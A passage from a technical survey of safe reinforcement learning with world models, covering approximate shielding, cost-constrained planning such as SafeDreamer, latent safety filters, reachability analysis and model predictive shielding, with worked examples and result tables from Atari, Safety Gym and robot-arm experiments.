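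These conditions are demanding at the experiments' settings. With $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and $n = 30$, the allowed error is 0.003 in every state. The 2024 paper lists $\delta = 0.01$, which requires about 1,300 rollouts under the first condition. With 512 rollouts, the same formula gives a failure probability of about 25%, although fewer rollouts would be enough if the model were exact.

For small environments, Goodall and Belardinelli also derive how much experience would make the model accurate enough. On a grid with four actions and four possible next cells, their formula gives about 14 million tries of each action in each cell (for an error of 0.003 and $\delta = 0.01$). The Atari agents took only 10 million steps in total, in games with far more states, although such bounds are usually loose and a model may become accurate with much less data. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that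 the condition on the model is strong and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

Even if both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the estimate for the agent's own policy. When the shield blocks an action, safety depends on how well the fallback has learned its task. All the components start untrained, so the shield provides little assurance of safety early in training.

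### Results in Atari games and continuous control

The first version of the method, in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, cut training violations in Seaquest from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. Goodall and Belardinelli then tested a version built on the newer DreamerV3 agent in five games. They compared it with plain DreamerV3 and with a Lagrangian version, which has no gate and reduces the reward by an adjustable penalty for violations.

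| Game | Violations, plain | Violations, Lagrangian | Violations, shielded | Best score, plain | Best score, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

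The shielded agent had the fewest violations of the three in every game, 21% to 97% fewer than the plain agent. It still broke the rules more than 10,000 times in each game. In Enduro, a racing game, two older agents without shields crashed less often than the shielded one. Each agent was trained only once, so we can't tell from these results how much they would vary with the random seed. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the high scores in Assault and Seaquest probably reflect the choice of rules, because avoiding hits and managing oxygen also help an agent score in these games.

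In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, a robot earns reward by reaching goal positions, and the shortest route often leads through a hazard. When Goodall and Belardinelli applied the unmodified shield to these tasks, the reward varied widely. They suspect that control kept switching between the agent's policy and the fallback policy. The agent's policy would steer toward the goal through the hazard, the fallback would brake, and at the next step the agent's policy would steer the same way again, so the robot would stay safe but not go around the hazard.

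To fix this, they gave the agent's policy some information about safety during training. In the simplest version, they subtracted the expected cost from its reward. The table compares this version with the Lagrangian agent over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Violations, shielded | Violations, Lagrangian | Reward, shielded | Reward, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 24,996 ± 6,627 | 17.32 ± 3.29 | 19.15 ± 0.92 |
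| PointGoal2 | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 52,157 ± 6,151 | 10.64 ± 2.61 | 15.78 ± 1.84 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 28,639 ± 4,644 | 8.87 ± 2.95 | 11.23 ± 4.10 |

These results are better evidence than the Atari results because they include repeated runs and a rule that conflicts with the reward. The shield cut violations by 43% to 63%, but the robots learned the task more slowly. In a run ten times as long on PointGoal1, the simple penalty became unstable, while two methods that adjust the training in more elaborate ways were more stable.

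### Simulating the fallback instead of the agent

*RECREG*, by the same two researchers, later changed what the rollout simulates. Only the first action comes from the agent's policy, and the fallback policy chooses the rest. The shield allows the first action if the fallback could still keep the agent safe.

This turns the policy-conditioned check into a recoverability check, so the shield lets even a car with a reckless policy coast towards the cliff as long as the fallback could still brake in time. The safety proof in *RECREG* holds for any agent policy, so nobody needs to be able to read the agent's plan, provided that the shield computes the fallback's risk correctly and the fallback is good enough from the starting states.

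*RECREG* also limits the total risk, as does ProbShield, an earlier method for environments whose probabilities are fully known. *RECREG* gives each step a risk allowance and requires the allowances to add up to no more than the overall limit. For example, a limit of 5% over 500 steps leaves 0.01% per step if the designers divide it evenly. An even split is usually too cautious, so the paper also describes a running budget that deducts only the immediate risk at each step. Allowances this small are hard to check by sampling. With 512 rollouts, a single unsafe one gives an estimated risk of 0.2%, so the shield cannot distinguish a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%.

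To keep the two policies from conflicting, training assigns a value of zero to any action the shield rejects. If rewards are never negative, the agent gains nothing by proposing that action again.

In small environments where the program can store a value for every state, *RECREG* reached the required safety level in almost all cases, averaged over ten seeds. Most of the misses came in the larger environments. A version for complex environments uses DreamerV3's recurrent state-space model, and its guarantee also requires an accurate model. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this version in Seaquest with five seeds. It earned more reward than their earlier shield and the Lagrangian agent while keeping violations low. One of the two rules in that test came close to describing good play, and plain DreamerV3 also rarely broke it. The other rule is a harder test of the model because it depends on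 history. Once the submarine has picked up a diver, it must surface within 30 steps. The shield had no separate counter for this, so the model's memory had to track the time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines the recovery idea with a different kind of world model, a Gaussian process, which estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions. A shield can use these estimates to be more cautious where data is scarce. Gaussian processes work poorly with inputs as large as images, so they suit a robot with a few sensors better than an agent that plays a game from the screen.

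## Putting the safety cost inside planning and training

The shields described so far leave the agent to pursue reward, and they intervene when it proposes something dangerous. Designers can instead include imagined safety violations in what the agent optimises. The agent then uses its world model to search for actions that earn reward and avoid violations, and no separate shield checks its choice before it acts.

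### Reward under a budget

Most of this work treats safety as a constrained decision problem. At each step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, typically 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If $J^R(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect and $J^C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, the task is

$$\max_\pi J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \leq b$$

where $b$ is the budget. Both totals usually count later steps for slightly less. The standard way to solve the problem folds the constraint into the objective:

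$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \geq 0} \; J^R(\pi) - \lambda \big(J^C(\pi) - b\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises when the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a hazard (reward 10, cost 6) or a detour (reward 7, cost 1), with an average cost budget of 2 per trip. The short route is worth $10 - 6\lambda$ and the detour $7 - \lambda$, so the robot takes the short route when $\lambda$ is below 0.6. This puts it over budget, so $\lambda$ rises. Above 0.6, the robot switches to the detour, its cost drops below the budget, and $\lambda$ falls, so training may alternate between the two routes. The best policy within the budget still deliberately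 drives through the hazard on one trip in five, for an average cost of 2 and an average reward of 7.6.

### Ranking imagined plans by cost, then by reward

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, add a cost predictor to DreamerV3's recurrent state-space model. In one version of their agent, a planner uses this predictor before every action:

1. The planner samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and runs each one through the world model.
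2. It takes each sequence's average predicted cost per step and multiplies it by the length of an episode. The sequence counts as safe if the result is below the budget.
3. If too few sequences are safe, it ranks all of them by predicted cost, lowest first. Otherwise it drops the unsafe ones and ranks the rest by predicted reward.
4. It samples new sequences similar to the top-ranked ones and repeats the ranking, for six rounds in total.
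5. The agent carries out the first action of a sequence from the final round, then plans again.

Huang and colleagues set the budget at 2 per episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, a sequence passes only if its predicted cost over 15 steps is below 0.03, so one collision predicted with near certainty rules it out. They avoided a budget of zero because the cost predictor returns a small positive number even in completely safe states, so no sequence would have passed. The planner also differs from a gate in that it always acts. If no sequence passes, it picks from those with the lowest predicted cost.

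Planning takes time, so another version uses the world model to train a policy instead. Each simulated run starts from a situation the agent has actually encountered and lasts 15 steps. Each update aims to raise the predicted reward and lower the predicted cost, using the current weight on predicted cost. Once trained, the policy chooses actions directly, without simulating their outcomes first.

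The main tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to the Safety Gym tasks. On five tasks with camera images, the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also combines a world model with a Lagrange multiplier, and had 94.3% less safety cost. These results are averages over five runs per task. Planning did better than the trained policy among moving obstacles. In a box-pushing task, only the trained policy reliably found the best technique, wedging the robot's head into a gap in the box.

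Two further tests compare the trained policy with plain DreamerV3, which ignores cost:

| Task | Reward, DreamerV3 | Reward, SafeDreamer | Cost, DreamerV3 | Cost, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing without skidding | 775.1 | 763.1 | 580.1 | 0.04 |
| Formula One track without hitting barriers | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 0.43 |

Avoiding skids barely reduced the agent's reward, while avoiding the barriers reduced it by about a fifth. In a driving simulator, the agent learned to wait for dense traffic to thin out. It reached its destination in all ten test drives, but it still spent an average of 2.2 steps per drive in a collision or off the road.

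The cost predictor's accuracy is limited by the latent state it takes as input. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of training that makes the latent state reproduce the camera image, the cost no longer fell. A likely reason is that the latent state then left out obstacles that have little effect on reward.

### A penalty that no reward can outweigh

An adjustable penalty settles at the level where the average safety cost meets its limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) instead calculates a fixed penalty large enough to outweigh any reward from a violation.

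The designers specify which states are violations. Other states are irrecoverable, such as when the car can no longer stop before the cliff. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation always follows within $H$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state. They make violations permanent by keeping the agent where it is and giving it a reward of $-C$ at every step from then on.

Let $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best collect $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ forever, which is worth

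$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe forever, which is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ even if it earns the lowest reward at every step. The safe action is therefore always better if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

Thomas and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$ in their experiments. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $\gamma^{10} \approx 0.904$ and $C$ must exceed about 0.106. This threshold is small because the penalty repeats at every step. Ten steps of full reward are worth about 9.56 after discounting, and an endless penalty of 0.106 from then on cancels almost exactly that amount. With $C = 0.05$, the agent would gain about 5 points by taking the reward and accepting the violation. The required penalty grows quickly with the horizon, to about 1.7 for $H = 100$ and 151 for $H =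 500$.

The result applies to the optimal policy in a deterministic environment. With a learned model, it also requires the model to predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. In a random environment, no value of $C$ sharply separates safe actions from unsafe ones. Two actions just above and just below a 10% risk limit carry nearly the same expected penalty, so a small difference in reward can decide between them. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, but it appears to contain an error. To isolate $C$, they divide by a quantity that is negative under their own definitions, which reverses the inequality.

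Thomas and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next state and ran the policy through them for ten steps at a time. Their theory uses the worst of the networks' predictions, but they took the average because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. On four simulated running robots, which must not fall over or hit their heads, the method matched or beat the rewards of several algorithms without world models, with a fraction of the violations. Two of those algorithms had a kind of gate. One switched to a recovery policy when a critic predicted danger, and the other rejected risky actions. Neither gate used a world model to look ahead, so this comparison doesn't show whether a penalty works better than a gate. They also ran a version with a world model but no penalty ($C = 0$). It learned about as efficiently but committed more violations, so the penalty itself reduced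 violations. Larger values of $C$ reduced them further, but the agent took longer to reach high rewards.

### Low cost from doing very little

An agent can also keep its cost low by hardly moving. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, ran SafeDreamer on tasks where the robot receives distance readings instead of images. They compared it with their own design, SPOWL, and with TD-MPC2, a planning agent that ignores cost. These are the results after 5 million steps:

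| Task | Reward / cost, TD-MPC2 | Reward / cost, SafeDreamer | Reward / cost, SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |

SafeDreamer had safety costs of zero but earned very little reward. Huang and colleagues had reported good rewards and nearly zero cost with this kind of input, so the outcome may depend heavily on the set-up.

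SPOWL combines a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier and a planner that looks three steps ahead. Latyshev and colleagues found that no fixed cost limit worked well for the planner. A limit of one violation per three-step plan allows about 70 violations over 200 steps, and much lower limits kept the agent from earning reward. SPOWL therefore takes its limits from its own policy. The planner keeps only action sequences whose predicted reward is at least the policy's average and whose predicted cost is no higher than the policy's average. Before acting, the agent compares the planned action with the policy's choice and uses the planned one only if its critics score it at least as well on both reward and cost. Over 60% of the actions came from the planner. The comparison works like a small gate inside the agent, although the planner, the policy and the critics all come from the same training.

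Long tasks make the problem worse, because an agent may have to move away from its goal, or pass close to danger, to get around an obstacle. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) divides the work between two policies. A high-level policy sets a nearby subgoal every few steps, and a low-level policy moves the robot there. A cost model estimates the probability that a position is safe, and training steers the high-level policy towards subgoals with a high estimate. For the low-level policy, the world model simulates a random number of steps towards the subgoal, and training raises the estimated safety of the final position. Gorbov and colleagues could not extend these rollouts beyond 10 steps because the world model's predictions diverged. Subgoals make short rollouts more useful, since the low-level policy only has to stay safe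 until it reaches the next subgoal.

In a C-shaped maze, a four-legged robot with this design reached the goal in 88% of attempts. Its average cost was 15.2, with a spread of 17.3, against a budget of 25. SafeDreamer had a similar cost of 13 but never reached the goal, and Gorbov and colleagues say that it and other single-policy methods looked safe there mainly because the robot stood still. In a harder, W-shaped maze, the robot with their design succeeded in 35% of attempts at a cost of 183, which meets the constraint because they set the budget for that maze at 200. An episode lasts at most 500 steps and each step too close to a wall adds 1 to the cost, so a robot can spend more than a third of an episode too close to walls and stay within the budget.

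### A robot trained inside a video model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a model inside a video generator, which predicts what the camera would show after each group of eight movements. The model produces 16 candidate trajectories for each starting scene. One network scores the predicted frames for progress on the task, and another estimates the probability that each movement touches an obstacle. A trajectory's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the budget for that cost is 0.2. Training then makes a trajectory more likely if its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost is higher than that of the other candidates for the same scene.

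The contact predictor learned from simulated examples, half of which contained collisions, so no real robot had to hit anything. In the tests, a simulated arm had to complete tasks without touching an obstacle. At Level I, the obstacle was near the target object. At Level II, which the robot never trained on, the obstacle was further away but in the arm's path.

The experiment also includes AEGIS, an outside check that uses the geometry of the scene to correct a finished policy's actions, and SafeVLA, which trains the policy under a cost budget without a world model. All the methods start from the same base policy. In the table, the share of successes with a collision is calculated from the two success rates.

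| Method | Success, Level I | Success without collision, Level I | Successes with a collision, Level I | Success, Level II | Success without collision, Level II | Successes with a collision, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% | 52.1% | 43.4% | 17% |
| Base policy with AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% | 33.1% | 30.5% | 8% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 12% |
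| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% | 57.0% | 49.6% | 13% |

SafeDojo completed the most tasks without a collision at Level I and matched SafeVLA at Level II. AEGIS did worse than the base policy on this measure, but it had the lowest share of collisions among the tasks it completed. The filter seems to have made the robot safer but much less able to finish tasks. The figures leave out collisions in failed attempts, so they don't fully rank the methods by safety.

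SafeDojo's policy also stayed well within its budget in imagination, with an average predicted cost of 0.101 in one test. According to the paper, this does not establish that the real constraint holds, and about one in six of the policy's successful Level I episodes included a collision. The results also depended on the starting value of $\lambda$. On one task, the rate of success without a collision was 38% when $\lambda$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. On a real robot, this rate averaged 70% across five tasks, with few trials.

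### Training against the check or gating with it

A budget on expected cost limits only the average, while a gate checks each action. With a budget of 25 violations per episode, an agent can break the rule 25 times in every episode, or 250 times in one episode out of ten and never in the others. That may be acceptable for wear on a motor, but not for collisions with people. In theory, a large fixed penalty like that of Thomas and colleagues removes this allowance, but their trained agents still committed violations.

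A more serious difference is in how the predictor's errors affect the agent. Suppose a contact predictor fails to detect glass. If it serves only as a gate, the robot breaks a glass when its task happens to lead it there. If it also supplies the training signal, it assigns no cost to routes past the glass, and any that are shorter than the alternatives earn more reward, so training steers the robot towards them. The agent learns to avoid what the predictor measures, which is not quite the same as avoiding harm. For example, SafeDojo's predictor learned from labels that record only whether contact occurred, so its cost signal doesn't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. When Latyshev and colleagues trained their cost critics on the lowest of several estimates, the resulting cost estimate was too low and the agent committed dangerous violations.

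A constraint learned in training also exists only in the policy's weights, so later training for a different task could weaken it without anyone noticing. That training would not weaken a recoverability gate, because the gate does not depend on the policy.

The argument for including the safety cost in training is that the agent learns to propose fewer dangerous actions, so the gate has fewer to catch. A gate on an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions has many chances to make a mistake, and it may leave the agent stuck, as the unmodified shield did in Safety Gym. AEGIS had to correct a policy that had never trained with it, which may be part of the reason the robot completed so many fewer tasks. If a gate catches 90% of dangerous proposals, an agent that makes 100 of them gets an average of 10 through, while an agent that has learned to make only 5 gets an average of 0.5 through.

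This calculation assumes that the gate still catches 90% after training. If the training signal came from the gate's own predictor, that predictor will probably rate the 5 remaining proposals as safe. A gate that catches only 20% of them lets 4 through. That is still fewer than 10, but the gate now blocks only one proposal, and its log of blocked actions would make the agent look safer than it is. Designers can reduce this problem by training the agent with one predictor and gating it with another, built from different data, so that the agent does not learn to exploit the gate's particular errors.

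## How far ahead to look and what to do instead

The rollouts described so far are short, often 15 steps or fewer. To limit computation and model error, designers want the shortest horizon that still gives a useful warning. How short it can be depends on where the point of no return lies. Past this point, as with the accelerating car in the first example, a violation is unavoidable even though none has happened yet. If the horizon is too short, the check won't detect the coming violation until the agent has already reached that point.

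### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car drives towards a cliff at $v = 20$ m/s, and full braking reduces its speed by $b = 5$ m/s every second. It needs 4 seconds to stop, and in that time it covers

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{400}{10} = 40 \text{ m}$$

At any distance below 40 m the car is still on the road, but it can no longer stay there.

A check can predict the car's path by assuming it will keep its present speed, and brake if that path crosses the edge. With a one-second horizon, the prediction covers 20 m, so the first warning comes with at most 20 m left. Even braking as hard as it can, the car goes over the edge at about 14 m/s or faster.

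A two-second horizon covers 40 m, exactly the stopping distance, but it is slightly too short because the check runs only at intervals. If it runs every 0.1 seconds, the car can pass a check with 41 m left and have only 39 m left at the next one. Adding one decision step to the horizon fixes this. A horizon of 2.1 seconds covers 42 m, so a car that has just passed a check still has at least 40 m left at the next one.

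In general the distance covered by the prediction, $vT$, must be at least the stopping distance $v^2/(2b)$, which gives

$$T \geq \frac{v}{2b}$$

plus one decision step. The required horizon doubles if the car goes twice as fast, and it also doubles on a wet road where the brakes work half as well. A fixed horizon therefore has to suit the worst conditions, and it is too cautious in all the others. At 5 m/s the car can stop in 2.5 m, but a 2.1-second horizon makes it brake 10.5 m from the edge.

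### Replacing the horizon with a value

Reachability analysis, a method from control engineering, does away with the fixed horizon. It gives each state a number that describes the worst moment on the best available escape. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, define it by the recursion

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a \in A} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

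Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is an action from the set $A$ of available actions, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows. The margin $\ell(s)$ measures how far the state is from failure and is negative if failure has already happened. The maximum picks the action with the best future, and the minimum keeps the smallest margin along the way. If $V(s)$ is negative, failure can no longer be avoided.

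For the car at 20 m/s, the margin is the distance to the edge, $d$, and the value is $d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance left after full braking. The value is 10 m when the car is 50 m from the edge, but −10 m when it is 30 m away, even though the margin is still 30 m.

The same recursion solves the earlier example, in which a car is 4 units from the edge at speed 2 and can change its speed by at most 1 per step. A negative distance means the car is past the edge.

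| Action now | Distances if the car brakes from then on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Coast | 2, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 1, −1, −2, −2 | −2 |

A gate that uses this value lets the car brake or coast but blocks acceleration. It checks recoverability with no limit on how far ahead it looks.

Computing $V$ is difficult, though using it afterwards takes only a look-up. The standard method stores a value for every point on a grid of states and applies the recursion until the values settle. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables require a million values and six require a trillion.

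### Latent safety filters

Many failures are also hard to express as a distance. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. It is hard to write down the physics of a soft bag or a formula for "about to spill", but people can recognise a spill in a photograph. The researchers therefore labelled camera images as failed or not failed and trained a classifier on the corresponding latent states of a world model. The classifier's output is the margin $\ell(z)$, where $z$ is the latent state.

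They then trained a network to estimate the value inside the world model, without further accidents on the robot:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted next latent state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's random predictions. The factor $\gamma$, just below 1, makes training converge to a single solution. A second network, the safety policy, learns to choose the action that keeps the value as high as possible.

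While the robot works, the filter simulates only one step with the proposed action. If the value of the predicted state is above a threshold (0.3 on the real robot), the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy chooses the action. The threshold is above zero to allow for errors in the learned value.

In a driving test with a known exact solution, the safety policy steered a simulated car clear of an obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where escape was possible. A version that received the car's true position succeeded from 246. A filter built on a world model trained on data without any right turns classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

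Another test used a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the value turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the fall until step 28, when they were already down. The table shows results from 50 runs and includes an alternative gate that blocks an action if a critic's risk estimate exceeds a threshold.

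| Gate | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had the best result, with 10 accidents instead of 18, though the difference could partly be luck. Halving the risk critic's threshold prevented only three more accidents and left the robot unable to finish most of its attempts.

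Nakamura and colleagues built the world model for the bag of Skittles from 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. They trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in about 11 of 15 runs (73.4%) without the filter and about 4 of 15 (26.4%) with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

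The same filter worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It overrode a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed sideways swings and left a secure grip alone. The filter has no access to the person's intentions, so this is a small demonstration that it doesn't need the plan of whoever proposes the actions.

The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee and can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

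### The cost of waiting until the last moment

In a later version of the bag task, the abrupt switch to the safety policy prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the failure classifier. The classifier learns only to tell "failed" from "not failed", so its output stays almost flat and then drops sharply at the boundary. The learned value has the same shape, so nearly all actions look equally safe until the last moment.

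They trained a smoother margin from the same yes-or-no labels by penalising abrupt changes in the classifier's output. They also added actions from the task policy to the value's training data, because a value trained only on cautious actions is unreliable for the actions it has to judge. The new filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$V(\text{next state}) \geq \alpha\, V(\text{current state})$$

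up to a small allowance for error, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For the car with 10 m to spare, $\alpha = 0.9$ means that at least 9 m must remain after the next step, so the car starts slowing before it reaches the limit. On the real robot, the share of runs that finished the task safely rose from 38% to 80%.

### Keeping a known escape available

Model predictive shielding, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), simulates an escape, whereas latent filters estimate whether one exists. As in *RECREG*, only the first simulated action comes from the agent, and a backup policy, such as full braking, chooses the rest. The action passes if the backup reaches a safe resting state within $N$ steps without a violation. If it doesn't, the backup takes over in the real world until the agent's proposals pass again.

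The safety proof holds for any agent policy but requires an exact model. The agent starts in a state from which the backup works. Every action that passes the gate's check leads to another such state, and if an action fails the check, the backup continues an escape that the gate has already simulated.

The simulation here has to last until the car stops, which takes $v/b$, or 4 seconds at 20 m/s. If it ends sooner, the gate treats the action as unsafe, so too short a horizon causes needless braking, whereas in the constant-speed check it can cause a crash. Bounded prescience shielding lacks this protection because its paths don't have to end in a safe resting state.

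A resting state is not always stable. A car with its brakes on stays put, but a walking robot that stands still can fall over. Bastani therefore splits the backup into a policy that brings the machine to rest and another that keeps it there, and calculates the region in which the second policy provably works. He tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving to the right. The learned policy was safe for the 200 steps it had trained on. Over 1,000 steps, its probability of being in a safe state fell to nearly zero, while the shielded version stayed at 100%. A version without the first backup policy was just as safe but barely moved, because it could never leave the region where balancing was certain to work.

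A fixed manoeuvre can miss other ways out. If the car is too close to brake but could still swerve, a braking backup blocks an action that was recoverable. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, searches for an escape at each step. In its simplest form it solves

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_L\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \;\; x_i \in X, \;\; u_i \in U, \;\; x_N \in S$$

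The agent proposes an action $u_L$, and the filter looks for its own plan, $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$. Every predicted state $x_i$ must satisfy the constraints $X$, every action must be in the set $U$ of physically possible actions, and the last state must be in a set $S$ where a simple controller is known to be safe. If a valid plan can begin with $u_L$, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as possible to one that can begin a valid plan. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one.

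Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) write in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor departures from the model can make such a filter fail. They propose a second optimisation that always has a solution. It allows constraint violations at a penalty and steers the system back to where the original filter works.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, compares the methods mainly by where the computing happens.

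| Method | Before use | At each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Compute a value for every state | Look up a value |
| Model predictive shielding | Design a backup policy and its safe resting states | Simulate the backup once |
| Predictive safety filter | Find a small final safe set | Search for an escape plan |

### Choosing the replacement action

*When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that detecting danger does not determine how to intervene. Latent shielding takes a random action as a last resort. Stopping is more common because it is simple to design and verify, but it does not take the task into account.

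In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) measure the loss as recovery regret, the average difference between the best return available when the backup takes over and the best return available after the backup's action. In one of their tasks, a robot must pass through openings in rotating walls to reach a goal. The ordinary backup pushes it back outside the first wall, the robot tries again, and by the end of training most runs never get through.

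Their alternative keeps the same test but changes what replaces a blocked action. A planner searches five steps ahead for the most rewarding path on which the ordinary backup would still work from every state. If it finds none, the ordinary backup acts. On eight tasks with moving obstacles, this shield intervened an average of 21 times per episode, compared with 90 for the ordinary shield, according to the paper's results table (its text gives 24.7 and 124.1). The average return was 11.9, compared with 7.3. Some of this gain comes from training, since the agent learns from the planner's actions.

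The search took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code. A car at 20 m/s travels 8 m in that time, so a designer would have to add the delay to the horizon or run the simple backup while the planner works.

Asking a person takes longer still. If an answer takes 10 seconds, the car needs 200 m of road on top of its 40 m stopping distance. A person can therefore decide what happens next only if the machine can wait safely, which for the car means stopping first.

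Stopping is a safe fallback only if the machine can safely stay stopped for as long as it may have to, which a car stalled on a railway crossing cannot. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The proposed action was always to keep the pan still, and a filter had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With an ordinary camera, it failed in 85% of trials because the latent state held too little information about temperature. A gate that could only keep the pan still would have burned the wax even with a perfect forecast.

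### What over-blocking costs

A filter that blocks too many actions leaves tasks unfinished, as happened with the rotating walls, and people may switch it off if it keeps interrupting harmless work.

A learned filter can't always avoid this. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions taken in similar latent states. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If 120 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one, the overlap is 12%. A filter that gives one verdict per cell must then refuse at least 12% of the safe actions to refuse every dangerous action in the data.

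The filters they tested use a classifier that can distinguish actions within a cell, and allow a small chance of missing a danger. Suppose the designers allow a 5% chance and have 99 dangerous examples that were not used in training. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest danger score among these examples, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above it. A new dangerous action then has at most a 5% chance of passing, provided it comes from the same distribution as the examples. This holds even for a poor classifier, but a poor classifier gives some dangerous actions low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

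Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use the safety labels: in a classifier on top of a finished world model, in the training of the world model itself, and in a separate encoder that learns only from those labels. In a visual navigation task, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With the same limit on missed dangers, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

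## When the imagined future is wrong

All these checks rely on predictions. If a prediction is too optimistic, the gate passes a dangerous action, and if it is too pessimistic, the gate blocks a harmless one. A good fallback policy doesn't help with the optimistic mistake, because the gate never switches to the fallback.

### Small errors that grow

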